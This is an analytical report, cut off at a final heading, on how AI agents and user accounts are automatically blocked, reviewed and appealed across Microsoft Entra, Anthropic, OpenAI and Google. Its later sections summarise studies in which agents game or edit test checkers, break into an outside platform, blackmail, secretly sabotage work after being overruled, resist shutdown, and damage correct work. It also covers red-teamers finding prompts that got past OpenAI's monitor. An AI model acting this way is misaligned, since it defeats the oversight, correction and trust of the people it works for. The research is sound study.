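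The policy also doesn't cover work that an agent does on behalf of a signed-in user, because Entra applies the user's policies to that work instead. Suppose the reporting agent gets a high risk level after signing in for a manager whose password has leaked. The agent policy would stop the agent's unrelated nightly job but not the work it does for the manager.

### The administrator's four responses

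Entra's Risky Agents report lists flagged agents with their risk levels and sponsors, the people responsible for them. Administrators can respond in four ways.

| Response | Effect on the agent | Effect on later detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm compromise | Sets its risk to high, which triggers any policy that blocks high-risk agents | Adds the administrator's finding to its detections |
| Confirm safe | Sets its risk to none | Tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity |
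| Dismiss risk | Marks the detected risk as no longer relevant | Tells the system to keep flagging similar activity |
| Disable | Prevents all its sign-ins through Entra | None documented |

Disabling an agent stops it without deciding whether the alarm was right. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that this keeps the identity and its metadata in place, so it suits an administrator who is still investigating. If she confirmed a compromise just to stop the agent, she would put an unproven accusation on its record.

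### False alarms and correct alarms about harmless activity

"Confirm safe" is for a false alarm. If a logging fault had counted each of the agent's three nightly sign-ins twenty times, the spike would not have been real, and the administrator would want the system to stop raising that alarm. "Dismiss risk" also covers what Microsoft calls a benign true positive, in which the system correctly detects something suspicious that turns out to be harmless. In its guidance for human accounts, Microsoft gives the example of a penetration test, a mock attack the company has ordered. The company would want the same alarm next time, since a real attack could look the same.

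Blocking the agent would be a mistake in both cases, even though the second alarm was correct. Entra stores the two responses under different labels, so a later reader can tell which one the administrator chose. She may still have chosen badly, and the label does not record her reasons.

The monthly report is harder to classify than the penetration test. The agent did sign in more often than usual, so the detection was correct and "dismiss risk" seems to fit. But Microsoft's *Dismiss user risk known issues*, an older page about human accounts, explains "confirm safe" as a statement that the account's real owner signed in and that nothing indicates a compromise. The monthly report meets that test. Careful administrators could agree on every fact and still choose differently, so it makes more sense to choose based on what should happen next month.

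### What each response does to the monthly report

On 1 March the agent signs in sixty-three times, and ID Protection flags a spike. If it rates the agent as high risk and the ready-made policy is on, the policy blocks the agent. Detections of this kind can take up to 48 hours to appear, so the agent has probably finished the report before the block, which instead stops the nightly sales figures on 2 or 3 March. The administrator finds the refused token requests in the sign-in logs, checks the schedule and sees that every sign-in was for the report.

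If she confirms the agent as safe, the nightly job can resume and April's report should not raise an alarm. Suppose an attacker then steals the agent's credentials and copies the suppliers' data on 1 May, using the same number of sign-ins as in March. Entra may not flag it. Microsoft doesn't define "similar activity", so the risk depends on what Entra checks. The attacker has little chance of going unnoticed if it checks the date and the systems involved. If it checks only the number of sign-ins, her confirmation has caused it to stop flagging sixty-three sign-ins on any night of the year.

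If she dismisses the risk, the nightly job should also resume, but April's report may cause another alarm and another block. By May she may be dismissing these alarms out of habit, including the one about the attack. The alarms protect the shop only if she checks each time which systems the agent entered and what it did there.

Disabling the agent prevents another spike, but it also stops the sales figures until somebody enables it again. If she wrongly confirms a compromise, the agent stays blocked, and the next person to open its record will see what looks like a past attack.

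The choice between "confirm safe" and "dismiss risk" depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the chance that a spike like this one is an attack, *S* the loss that an alarm would prevent if it were, and *C* the cost of wrongly blocking the agent. Continuing to flag such spikes is worthwhile if

*p* × *S* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If a wrong block costs the shop $500 and an alarm would prevent a loss of $100,000, the alarm is worth keeping if at least about one spike in 200 is an attack. But *S* includes only losses that the alarm can still prevent. If an attacker copies everything on the first night, a detection that appears two days later can't prevent that loss, which makes the alarm less valuable.

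The administrator could instead exclude the reporting agent from the blocking policy and keep dismissing the alarms. The sales figures would keep arriving while she looked into each spike. However, the risk level is the only condition a policy for agent identities can use, so she can't limit the exclusion to sign-in spikes. The policy would no longer block the agent even if its activity matched a known attack. She can change which agents and which risk levels lead to a block, but Microsoft documents no way to change how much a spike counts toward the risk level.

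### What Microsoft documents only for human accounts

When an administrator confirms a human user as safe, ID Protection removes the detections and puts the account into a learning mode to relearn how the person normally uses it. Microsoft documents no such mode for agents. It says "confirm safe" is meant to prevent further flags on similar activity, but does not explain how that changes an agent's baseline or how long the change lasts.

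The older page on human accounts gives some reason for doubt. At that time, confirming a sign-in as safe did not by itself stop ID Protection from flagging later sign-ins with the same properties. Microsoft recommended having the user pass an extra identity check, which helped train the system, but an agent cannot do that. If the button for agents has the same limitation, April's report will trigger an alarm whichever response the administrator chose in March.

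People can also often clear their own risk by passing an identity check or changing a password, while an agent has to wait for an administrator. The August documentation describes a ready-made policy that guides high-risk users through recovery instead of blocking them entirely. Entra evaluates some human sign-ins as they happen, but all its detections for agents are "offline", meaning it calculates them after the sign-in. Even the 48-hour figure comes from Microsoft's general guide to risk detections, which is mostly about human accounts. According to the same guide, medium and high risk levels remain until someone resolves or dismisses them.

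### Who can restore an agent, and how long the evidence lasts

The administrator is closer to an independent reviewer than Codex's reviewer is when it reassesses its own denial. She did not make the detection, can check a schedule that ID Protection may not have, and can overturn the result. But she may have turned on the blocking policy herself.

Only people with certain administrator roles can use the report, and the agent cannot object through it. The sponsor may know best why the agent was busy on 1 March, but has limited powers. Sponsors can disable an agent but need help from an owner or administrator to enable it again, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of documentation changes. This is a sensible precaution against restarting a hijacked agent too easily. But Microsoft documents no procedure for requesting a review of a wrong block, so a sponsor has to find the right administrator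 and persuade that person to look.

The evidence also expires, because Microsoft keeps agent detections for up to 90 days. An administrator who examines a spike on 1 June can compare it with the April and May spikes, but the March one is gone. For a quarterly report, the previous spike would be at or just past the limit. A company can keep detections longer by exporting them to its own storage, but it has to set this up in advance.

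An agent might stay blocked after the evidence for the block is gone. Microsoft acknowledges that a human account can still have a risk level when the detections behind it no longer appear in Microsoft's reports. If agents work the same way, an operator who complains late may find that nobody can explain the block.

### Missing error rates and the move to partial restrictions

Microsoft has published no false-positive or false-negative rates for its agent detections. Its deployment guide, *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*, says "legitimate agents are unaffected", but it also lists "confirm safe", a response Microsoft provides for false positives. There is also little independent evidence of the detections' accuracy. In July 2026, Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* said it was unclear whether they were fully enabled, and quoted Microsoft's statement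 that they were all "offline". Microsoft uses "offline" for detections calculated after a sign-in, so the statement does not show that they were switched off.

A company can measure part of the error rate itself by running the policy in report-only mode, reviewing every agent it would have blocked, and counting the harmless ones, including those whose alarms were technically correct. This shows what share of blocks would have been mistaken at that company, provided the trial is long enough to include its monthly and quarterly jobs. It does not show how many compromised agents ID Protection missed.

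In October 2026 Microsoft announced a less drastic approach. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions* (2026), Dynamic Agent Risk will update an agent's risk continuously as it works, and Dynamic Conditional Access will be able to restrict the agent without stopping it. For example, if an expense agent encounters suspicious instructions and attempts an unrelated action, it could lose permission to approve expenses but still be able to review them.

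The shop's reporting agent might then keep its access to the sales figures during an investigation. A wrong intervention would do less harm, which would strengthen the case for dismissing a spike instead of teaching the system to ignore it. But the intervention could become harder to review. If the risk level changes every few minutes, the administrator will need a record of the level and the signals at the moment of the restriction, because both may be quite different by the time she opens the report.

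## Suspended accounts and downgraded models: how AI companies handle appeals

In Entra, the administrator who restores an agent works for the company that runs the agent. When Anthropic or OpenAI suspends a customer's account, only the AI company's staff can restore it. They usually know little about the customer's business, and the customer may be able to reach them only through a form.

### The Belo suspension

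Belo is a Latin American app for international transfers, currency exchange and prepaid cards. Mint reported that Anthropic suspended more than 60 of the company's Claude accounts on 18 April 2026. Employees lost access to their conversation histories and their integrations with other software.

Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, posted Anthropic's notice on X. As quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected "a high volume of signals" that violated its Usage Policy, and that its staff had reviewed the signals to validate the finding. The notice did not name the rule or describe the signals, and Molina wrote that he had no idea which policy Belo had broken. To appeal, he had to fill in a Google Form.

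His complaint went viral. More than 15 hours after his first post, Molina announced that Anthropic had restored the accounts. "Apparently it was a false positive," he wrote. He also posted an email in which Anthropic apologised for the inconvenience and said it had investigated the appeal. Belo had lost access before Molina's first post, so it was without Claude for somewhat longer.

"False positive" is Molina's phrase, and Anthropic has not publicly explained the reversal. The signals may have been wrong, or they may have been accurate but harmless. One employee may also have broken a rule, and Anthropic decided that suspending the whole company was excessive. It is also unclear what got the case reviewed. Anthropic credited the appeal in its email, while Molina credited the publicity. They could both be right if the viral post got his form reviewed sooner.

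If the notice is right that staff checked the signals before the suspension, a human review had already failed once. The second reviewer may have had more evidence than the first, or may only have spent more time on the case. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which, or whether Anthropic changed anything to prevent similar suspensions.

Another company had less success, at least at first. *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a Hacker News post by alpinisme, described how about 70 people at an agricultural technology company woke up to suspension emails. Each email invited its recipient to appeal personally, so alpinisme first assumed the ban was individual and searched recent chats for a cause, wondering whether fertiliser or GPS satellites had triggered it. The company submitted the form and had heard nothing a day and a half later. A message to an Anthropic employee who had joined the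 discussion of Belo's case also went unanswered. This is one side's account and it ends before the outcome, so it doesn't prove that publicity decides appeals.

It does describe a danger for operators. The company's API account, which lets its software call Claude, kept working, but its administrators could no longer open the usage and billing pages because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. An agent on that account could have continued working and spending money while the people responsible for it were locked out.

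Under the current procedure in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a user whose own account is in good standing can see at login that an organisation is on hold and click "Request a review". A banned user must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Individual subscribers banned under the Usage Policy can still export their data, although Anthropic may limit the export depending on the violation. Anthropic also warns that replies are slower than usual.

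### What Anthropic's appeal figures can show

Anthropic (2026) publishes half-yearly counts of bans, appeals and overturned bans on its Transparency Hub page. The earlier rows below come from the January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025 editions of the page. The percentages are calculated from the page's rounded counts.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Bans appealed | Overturn rate | Bans overturned |
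|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both grew about eightfold, while overturned bans grew about twenty-five-fold. More than one appeal in ten succeeded, up from one in thirty in the previous half-year.

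The threefold rise in the overturn rate could mean that Anthropic's bans became less accurate, but it could also come from more careful reviewers or a change in the kinds of bans. Anthropic also bans people for breaking its terms of service or opening an account in an unsupported country. A customer whose location it got wrong can probably disprove the charge more easily than one accused of misuse, so a larger share of location bans could raise the overturn rate. Anthropic mentions these other grounds only in the two later editions, so the upper two rows may not be directly comparable with the lower two.

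None of the percentages is the error rate. The overturn rate covers only people who appealed, and they are not a random sample. Someone whose business depends on Claude has a strong reason to appeal, whether or not the ban was fair, while someone with a free account may not bother. One Reddit user quoted in TechRadar's *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* had lost ChatGPT and Claude accounts and would simply open new ones.

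Let *a* be the share of bans that people appeal, *e*₁ the share of appealed bans that are wrong, and *e*₂ the share of unappealed bans that are wrong. Then

share of all bans that are wrong = *a* × *e*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *e*₂.

If each ban led to at most one appeal and reviewers decided every appeal correctly, then 3.5% of Anthropic's bans in the latest period were appealed, and 10.6% of those were wrong. The overall error rate still depends almost entirely on how many unappealed bans were wrong, which nobody has published. Anthropic wrongly banned about 53,000 accounts (0.46% of all bans) if one unappealed ban in a thousand was wrong, or about 592,000 (5.2%) if one in twenty was. Reviewing a random sample of unappealed bans would narrow this range.

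The 0.37% in the last column is a rough minimum for the rate of mistaken bans. It counts only bans that Anthropic itself reversed, but reviewers may restore some accounts as a second chance, and some appeals decided in early 2026 may concern bans from late 2025. Reviewers can also reject good appeals, which would make the true number of mistakes higher.

The figures do not show what share of harmless accounts Anthropic bans, because they do not include the number of harmless accounts.

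The counts also include ordinary chat users, so operators of agents cannot learn from them how often Anthropic stops agents by mistake or how operators' appeals turn out. It is unclear whether the 42,000 include Belo's reversal and, if so, whether it counts as one overturned ban or as more than sixty.

### How OpenAI switched users to a weaker model

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it began rerouting suspicious traffic from that model to the weaker GPT-5.2. OpenAI could not rule out that the new model was able to automate serious cyberattacks, so it added monitoring that earlier models did not have.

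OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity, and a slower model then classifies it as low-risk, high-risk but possibly legitimate, or plainly harmful. OpenAI also tracks each account's risk over time and may warn, restrict, suspend or ban it, with human review in some high-risk cases.

OpenAI set the monitor to catch as much as possible, accepting that it would sometimes stop low-risk work. On a test of difficult cases, the monitor's second stage caught 77.8% of the dangerous user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. For the model's responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%. Most of the flags on this test were therefore wrong. The test does not show what share would be wrong in ordinary use, where cases are easier to judge but dangerous ones are much rarer.

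Suppose the developer at the online shop asks her coding agent to test the new returns page for security flaws. The agent tries to request refunds on other customers' orders, as a thief might. The monitor flags this, and GPT-5.2 starts answering the agent's requests.

A user could find the name of the responding model in the API's request logs. At launch, OpenAI showed a notice about rerouting only in an early test version of Codex's command-line program, and promised to add it to the other versions within days. *Ask HN* (2026) describes how Codex suddenly became slower and felt different to one user on 12 February. The user turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 recorded as the model behind a completed response. This is good evidence that the model was switched, but not of why.

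A user who thought the switch was a mistake could report it with Codex's `/feedback` command, but OpenAI did not promise to reply or to restore access. To get the stronger model back, the user had to pass an identity check and join the Trusted Access for Cyber programme. A company could ask its OpenAI representative to enrol a whole team.

OpenAI recognised that not everyone would want to join the programme, so it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. Under an account-level check, the security test on the returns page could also affect an unrelated agent that writes product descriptions on the same account. Under a request-level check, only the suspicious request would go to the weaker model. A wrong flag would still affect the shop, but it would disrupt less of the shop's work.

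### Which reports of over-flagging OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI acknowledged in February that its monitors might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. It expected the rerouting to affect only a very small portion of traffic but did not publish a count. *Ask HN* links to a complaint in Codex's public code repository. Anyone can file a complaint there, so this one does not show that OpenAI agreed with it.

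The evidence for a fault in July is firmer, but it concerns another system. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an article on a personal blog, reports that Codex version 0.144.0 changed the instructions given to Auto-review, the model that checks individual commands, and that Auto-review then began to treat ordinary pushes to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI withdrew the change four days later. OpenAI's release note, quoted in the article, attributes the withdrawal to "a prompting regression", meaning that new wording had made Auto-review worse.

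The release note confirms that something went wrong with Auto-review, but doesn't specify which commands Auto-review blocked. It contains no evidence about the monitor that reroutes suspected cyber misuse. The article treats problems with both systems as one crisis, and lists user complaints about cyber flags beside the rollback. For example, one user complained on 11 July that Codex kept hiding the results of authorised defensive work on a local repository. That complaint may be justified, but the release note doesn't support it.

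The rollback restored the old instructions for everybody at once, which shows how a company can correct a whole class of errors without deciding any appeals. A developer whose push had failed on 10 July would have found that it worked again, but would not have learned whether anyone had looked at her case.

### OpenAI's current rules

By June, OpenAI had given Codex users more control over the switch to a weaker model. When a request to certain GPT-5.6 models needed an extra safety check, the user could wait or retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI said this control would not switch models silently. It also said a safety notice was not in itself a finding that the user had broken its rules.

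The account-level checks remained, however, and new activity that looked risky could prolong them. A user could give a mistaken response a thumbs-down, but this did not immediately lift the checks. By late July, OpenAI had removed the passage about these checks from its page *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. It may have ended the checks or just shortened the page.

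OpenAI has not stopped rerouting requests either. In November, it still listed messages telling users that a request had gone to a fallback model. An entire organisation can also still lose access, so OpenAI has at best partly carried out its February plan.

When OpenAI temporarily withdraws access from software that calls its models directly, the software receives an error labelled `cyber_policy`. An operator who needs access back before a seven-day period ends has to contact support. OpenAI sets no deadline for answering, so its answer could come too late to get the agent back to work any sooner.

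OpenAI can also block single requests, sometimes in the middle of a response, from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. These organisations will probably have to bring more of the evidence to an appeal, because OpenAI may not have kept the disputed exchange. OpenAI asks anyone who reports repeated mistakes for the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task. An operator whose agent runs overnight should save these details automatically.

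The rules on biology and chemistry can be harsher. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI may first delay responses while it runs further checks. If an organisation repeatedly reaches a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning. If the activity continues, usually past seven days, OpenAI cuts the organisation off. When it is highly confident that one of a business's users has broken the rules, it blocks that user's identifier instead.

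OpenAI adds that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". Suppose it mistakenly blocks a student who uses a company's agent for help with biology homework. Even if the company persuaded OpenAI that the student was harmless, the identifier would stay blocked. The company could issue a new identifier, but OpenAI asks businesses to stop blocked users from returning under new accounts, so without an exception for proven mistakes, the student would have no permitted way to regain access.

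### Trusted status instead of a review

OpenAI had a good reason to offer identity checks, since people with different intentions can make the same request. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a developer might ask in order to fix the code and an attacker in order to break into it. If the wording is identical, reading it more carefully won't reveal the sender's intent, but knowing who sent it might help. One identity check can also prevent trouble with hundreds of later requests.

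But the identity check only establishes who the developer is and whether she qualifies for the programme. In an appeal, a reviewer would examine what the agent did to the returns page and decide whether the monitor should have flagged it. The developer could pass the check and get the stronger model back without anyone deciding whether the flag was wrong, so trusted status is closer to an exception than to a reversal.

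Joining the programme, now called Daybreak, is also a lot to ask of someone who has done nothing wrong. Individual members need a paid plan, stricter login protection and a physical security key, and the programme is not available in every region. A security researcher may find this reasonable, but a web designer whom the monitor has mistaken for a hacker has little use for special access to hacking tools and only wants the mistake corrected.

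OpenAI warns approved customers that it may still block or reroute their requests, and *Ask HN* reports another switch after a successful identity check. Keeping some safeguards is reasonable because an attacker could hijack a verified company's agent, which an identity check would not detect.

The identity check can itself go wrong. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In a separate incident, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual members affected. It apologised and accepted that the error was its own, but told them to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of approval. Removing access could have been justified for anyone the fault had let in without qualifying, but members who did qualify also had to reapply.

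OpenAI could still use trusted status to improve the monitor by reviewing a sample of the flags on verified security teams doing authorised work, since many of these are likely to be false positives. If it only gives those teams more freedom, it will get fewer complaints, but the monitor will keep making the same mistakes about everyone else.

### Why bans are fast and notices short

Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, a volume that is a strong reason to automate the work. Spending one minute on each account would keep about 130 employees busy for eight hours a day, weekends included. Waiting for human review could also give an attacker hours of further use. Anthropic instead relies on classifiers, mostly versions of Claude that look for particular violations in real time, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

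Reviewing appeals takes much less work than reviewing every ban. Anthropic received about 2,200 appeals a day, and fewer than fifty people could handle them even if each took ten minutes. The number of bans may explain why nobody looks closely at each one beforehand, but it is a weaker excuse for reviewing appeals carelessly.

Secrecy is easier to justify. OpenAI keeps some details of its cyber safeguards private because attackers could use them. In one test, hired attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for prompts that would reliably get past OpenAI's monitor, and found six that worked on every example. If OpenAI told each suspended user which words had triggered the monitor, real attackers would presumably need less time to get past it.

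That argument is a better reason to withhold how the detector works than to withhold which rule the user is suspected of breaking. Anthropic could have told Belo whether it suspected fraud, hacking or something else without revealing its detection methods. Even a broad label helps an innocent user respond. After OpenAI closed tanwe's ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse", tanwe, a recruiter, could explain the likely cause in *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*. Tanwe had been using ChatGPT to sort the CVs of security specialists, which were full of phrases such as "exploit development".

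OpenAI rejected tanwe's appeal and refused to consider another. The rejection contained a sentence that other users had quoted from their own rejections, so tanwe concluded that no human had read the appeal. A person who answers many appeals will also use standard text, so the shared wording doesn't prove this, but tanwe couldn't tell a considered rejection from an automatic one. One sentence about the CVs would have shown that somebody had understood the explanation, without putting OpenAI's secrets at risk. A forum reply later moved the case to a support ticket, so the rejection may not have been final.

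Other users describe the same frustration. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer, sergeykomlev, asked OpenAI to give specific reasons so that people could learn from a warning, and reported that OpenAI answered an appeal only by saying that the decision stood. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 complained of a warning after ordinary web design work. A forum reply suggested that a page editor built with Codex might have triggered the warning, but said that only a manual review could confirm the cause. These complaints come from people who lost or were still waiting, and people whose appeals succeeded have less reason to post.

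Under its general policy, *Transparency and content moderation*, OpenAI "may" notify a user of its reasons and "may" reassess a decision after an appeal, but it does not commit to either. European law can require it to do more.

Google's customers have also complained of unanswered appeals. *Google AI Pro subscriber* (2026) is by a customer who lost access to Antigravity, Google's app for coding agents, and appealed on 20 May. The form gave a response time of 24 to 72 hours, but after about a week the customer had no reply to the appeal. Google's support team for paying subscribers had suggested contacting GitHub, a different company.

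### Google's statement on mistaken suspensions

In November 2026 a developer lost access to his entire Google account, and other users feared they could lose their email and photos for using Google's AI tools. Google responded on 30 November with a statement on X, which NDTV Profit's *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?* reproduces in full. Google admitted that the suspension was a mistake. It said that an automated system that looks for hijacked accounts had caused it, and that the developer's use of Gemini or Antigravity was unrelated.

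The developer came to accept this. According to ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026), he thought he had probably set off the fraud detection by activating a gift subscription on an account he had not used for some time. His case is therefore weak evidence of how accurately Google detects misuse of its AI tools, although many users took it as a warning about that.

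Google defended fast suspensions by saying that hijacking victims first want to know whether it has locked the intruder out. It called false positives rare but gave no figure. It promised to reduce them and, from 1 December, to let many more people unlock their accounts with a code sent to their phone. Those who can't do so may appeal, and Google said it does not delete emails, photos or files during a temporary lock.

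A phone code suits this kind of mistake because the suspicion is that the wrong person is using the account, which the owner can disprove in seconds. It would not have helped Belo or tanwe, who needed someone to review what they had done, since nobody had questioned their identity.

Google also said that when people actually misuse Gemini or Antigravity, it normally warns them first and then disables only that service, not the rest of their Google account. TechRadar reports that Google has rewritten Antigravity's terms to match. However, NDTV Profit notes that Google's broader generative AI policy still lets it restrict a whole account in some circumstances after repeated violations. Operators would therefore be wise to keep their agents and their company's email on separate accounts.

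## Whether the agent itself should be able to object

In the appeals described so far, a person objected on the agent's behalf. The online shop's update agent lost its credentials at 2 a.m., and its operator did not read the log until 8. If the agent could have objected immediately and pointed to the calendar entry, a reviewer might have restored the credentials before many orders failed. But an agent that had been hijacked or had made an honest mistake could have sent the same message.

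### Why companies discount what the agent says

Companies train agents to finish tasks, and a block gets in the way of finishing. Trębacz and colleagues write that this creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle, which is why OpenAI uses a separate reviewer. OpenAI also monitors Codex for attempts to game that reviewer, and its limit on repeated denials is partly meant to reduce such attempts. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test of whether agents stop when told to, lists the task's priority among the reasons agents gave for not complying.

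Anthropic keeps the agent's explanations from Claude Code's classifier for a similar reason. It expects the agent to offer "persuasive rationalizations", such as claiming that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. The agent may believe what it claims, as when it mistakes a colleague's branch for its own, so making it more honest would not prevent every false claim.

An agent that appealed every block could also overwhelm the people reviewing its appeals, because it can write a fluent appeal in seconds, while a reviewer may need ten minutes to check it.

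These are good reasons to give an agent's assurances little weight, but weaker reasons to ignore its factual claims. A reviewer would have to trust the agent to accept "This job is definitely mine", but could check the claim "The job list shows this user's name beside the job". Claude Code's classifier receives neither kind of statement, and Anthropic accepts that the classifier sometimes lacks a useful fact as a result.

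### What the agent may know

When a monitor blocks an agent, the agent may be the only party with the relevant facts. The shop's agent had read the calendar and the list of servers due for an update, while the monitor had only three signals. An agent might also be less likely to choose a forbidden way to raise a problem if it has a permitted one.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates both points. OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible as set up. Instead of reporting the problem, the agents looked for ways around it and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They continued for days after they had the correct answer because they wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) suggests that if the agents had reported this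 belief, a person could have corrected it. OpenAI's review named difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as one of four patterns that contributed to the incident.

### An experiment with a reporting channel

Gomez tested whether a reporting channel changes what coding agents do. She used nine programming problems whose checking programs rejected some correct solutions or relied on wrong test data. An agent could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or by editing the tests. Its situation resembled that of an agent facing a mistaken monitor, since it could do the job properly and still have its solution rejected.

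In some runs, the agent had a tool for reporting the fault to an independent authority instead of carrying on. In others, it had a written policy against cheating, or both the policy and the tool. Gomez also tried a brief instruction in the prompt. He tested eight models from five companies, with 360 runs for each arrangement.

| What the agent had | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% |
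| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| The reporting channel | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The channel and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the channel and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and all the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before, so they do not seem to have used reports as an excuse to give up. The channel alone helped less than the policy alone, and one of the Gemini models cheated more than usual when it had only one of the two measures.

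Agents filed 154 reports, and in 152 of those runs they did not cheat. Gomez takes this as a sign that reporting replaces cheating, but it could also mean that the agents most likely to report were those least likely to cheat anyway. The table is better evidence because it compares the same models on the same problems with and without the channel. However, agents were told in the channel's instructions that reporting was "always preferable to gaming the tests", and that advice may explain some of the improvement. Gomez also dropped six models after a first round because they cheated too rarely, so 23.6% is not a typical rate.

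All but one of the reports correctly identified the fault in the checker. A monitor that read the agents' visible reasoning and code comments identified the fault in 38.2% of the runs where the channel was available, and adding the reports raised this to 48.3%. The agents therefore supplied information their operator would otherwise have missed.

These runs don't show how often an agent reports a fault that isn't there, which someone reviewing appeals would need to know. Every problem in them had a real fault, and Gomez tested problems with sound checkers only without the channel. Gomez also cites other work in which misaligned agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors, so agents with something to gain may not report as honestly as these did.

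### What simulated scenarios can show

In 2025, Gomez tested a reporting channel on ten models in a simulated company where an agent could resort to blackmail. The channel came with a promise of a pause and an independent review, which is close to what an appeal offers. With the channel, the rate of harmful actions fell from 38.73% to 1.21%.

A simulation like this can show that a model behaves differently when it has another option, but not how often agents blackmail people in real companies, because researchers built the scenario to make blackmail tempting. A model may also recognise the situation as a test, especially if the scenario has been published. *ShutdownMod* points out that published scenarios can end up in the training data of later models.

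Newer models have made the original scenarios less useful. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage, and found no harmful actions in 48 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The models may have become safer, or they may have recognised a well-known test. Either way, scenarios that produce no harmful actions cannot show whether a channel reduces them, and the paper calls for harder and less public ones.

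It is also unclear whether channels will keep working as models improve. Gomez argues that they should, because a more capable agent finds more faults to report. *AM-Bench* (2026), a collection of tests for misbehaving agents, cites earlier work in which prompt interventions helped with smaller models but became unreliable with more capable ones. A channel is more than a prompt instruction, but it still depends on the agent choosing to use it.

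We can learn little from either of Gomez's experiments about what an agent does after losing its appeal. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant simulation, in which an AI research agent reads that it has twice objected to a training run, and that the project leader has overruled it and restricted its right to post. Gemini 3.1 Pro then secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Only one of the other eleven models interfered secretly, in a single run, although most sometimes interfered openly without permission.

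This is a reason not to assume that an agent will accept a decision just because somebody has listened to its objections. It is weaker evidence about independent review, since the person who overruled the agent ran the disputed project and then limited the agent's ability to object. The objections were also part of the scenario's backstory, so the model had not gone through the process itself. Lynch and colleagues deliberately looked for alarming behaviour and adjusted the scenario to some of the models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

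### Agents that accept false accusations

An agent can also fail to defend itself when it has done nothing wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 365 tasks in which an agent faces a false accusation about correct work. In one task, a senior colleague blames a website's approved security certificate for a fault and asks the agent to fix it. The agent's files support the existing setup, but the evidence that would settle the matter is in a system it cannot reach. The agent should leave the setup alone and ask for that evidence.

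The researchers measured false confessions and damage separately. For confessions, another model read each run and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1 based on how far the agent accepted the blame. The false confession score is the average multiplied by 100. The model agreed with human experts on 85% of the labels they checked. For damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of later events, such as sixty secure connections to the website, and checked whether any failed because of the agent's changes.

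The table gives the results for six of the fourteen models, all running in Claude Code. A run counts as a false confession if it scored at least 0.5.

| Model | Runs with a false confession | Runs with damaged work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

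On average across the fourteen models, agents confessed falsely in about 30% of runs and damaged correct work in about 36%. In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that the site needed the certificate, then removed it anyway, which took the site off its secure connection. Three other models with the same evidence left the certificate in place and asked the provider to check.

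Stronger models confessed less, but they did not always act on what they knew. In 11.5% of its runs, Claude Opus 5 correctly cited the evidence supporting the work and then damaged the work anyway. Agents were also worse at defending work they had just finished than work they had taken over with saved evidence. This matters because automated interventions often interrupt an agent in the middle of a job.

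The researchers then tried a rule that required new, independently checkable evidence before an agent could undo verified work. They tested it on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four coding tools. The false confession score fell from 37.6 to 16.3, and the share of runs with damage fell from 41.9% to 13.2%. They also tested software that blocked destructive commands until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the commands. This reduced the share of runs with damage slightly further, to 11.9%, but left more false confessions.

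The rule looks useful, but the test favours it. Every accusation was false, and the deciding evidence was never available, so an agent that rejected all criticism would have scored perfectly. Mao and colleagues suggest extending the tests to justified accusations. Until someone does, we can't tell whether the rule makes agents better at judging accusations or just more likely to reject them.

### What a confession or silence is worth

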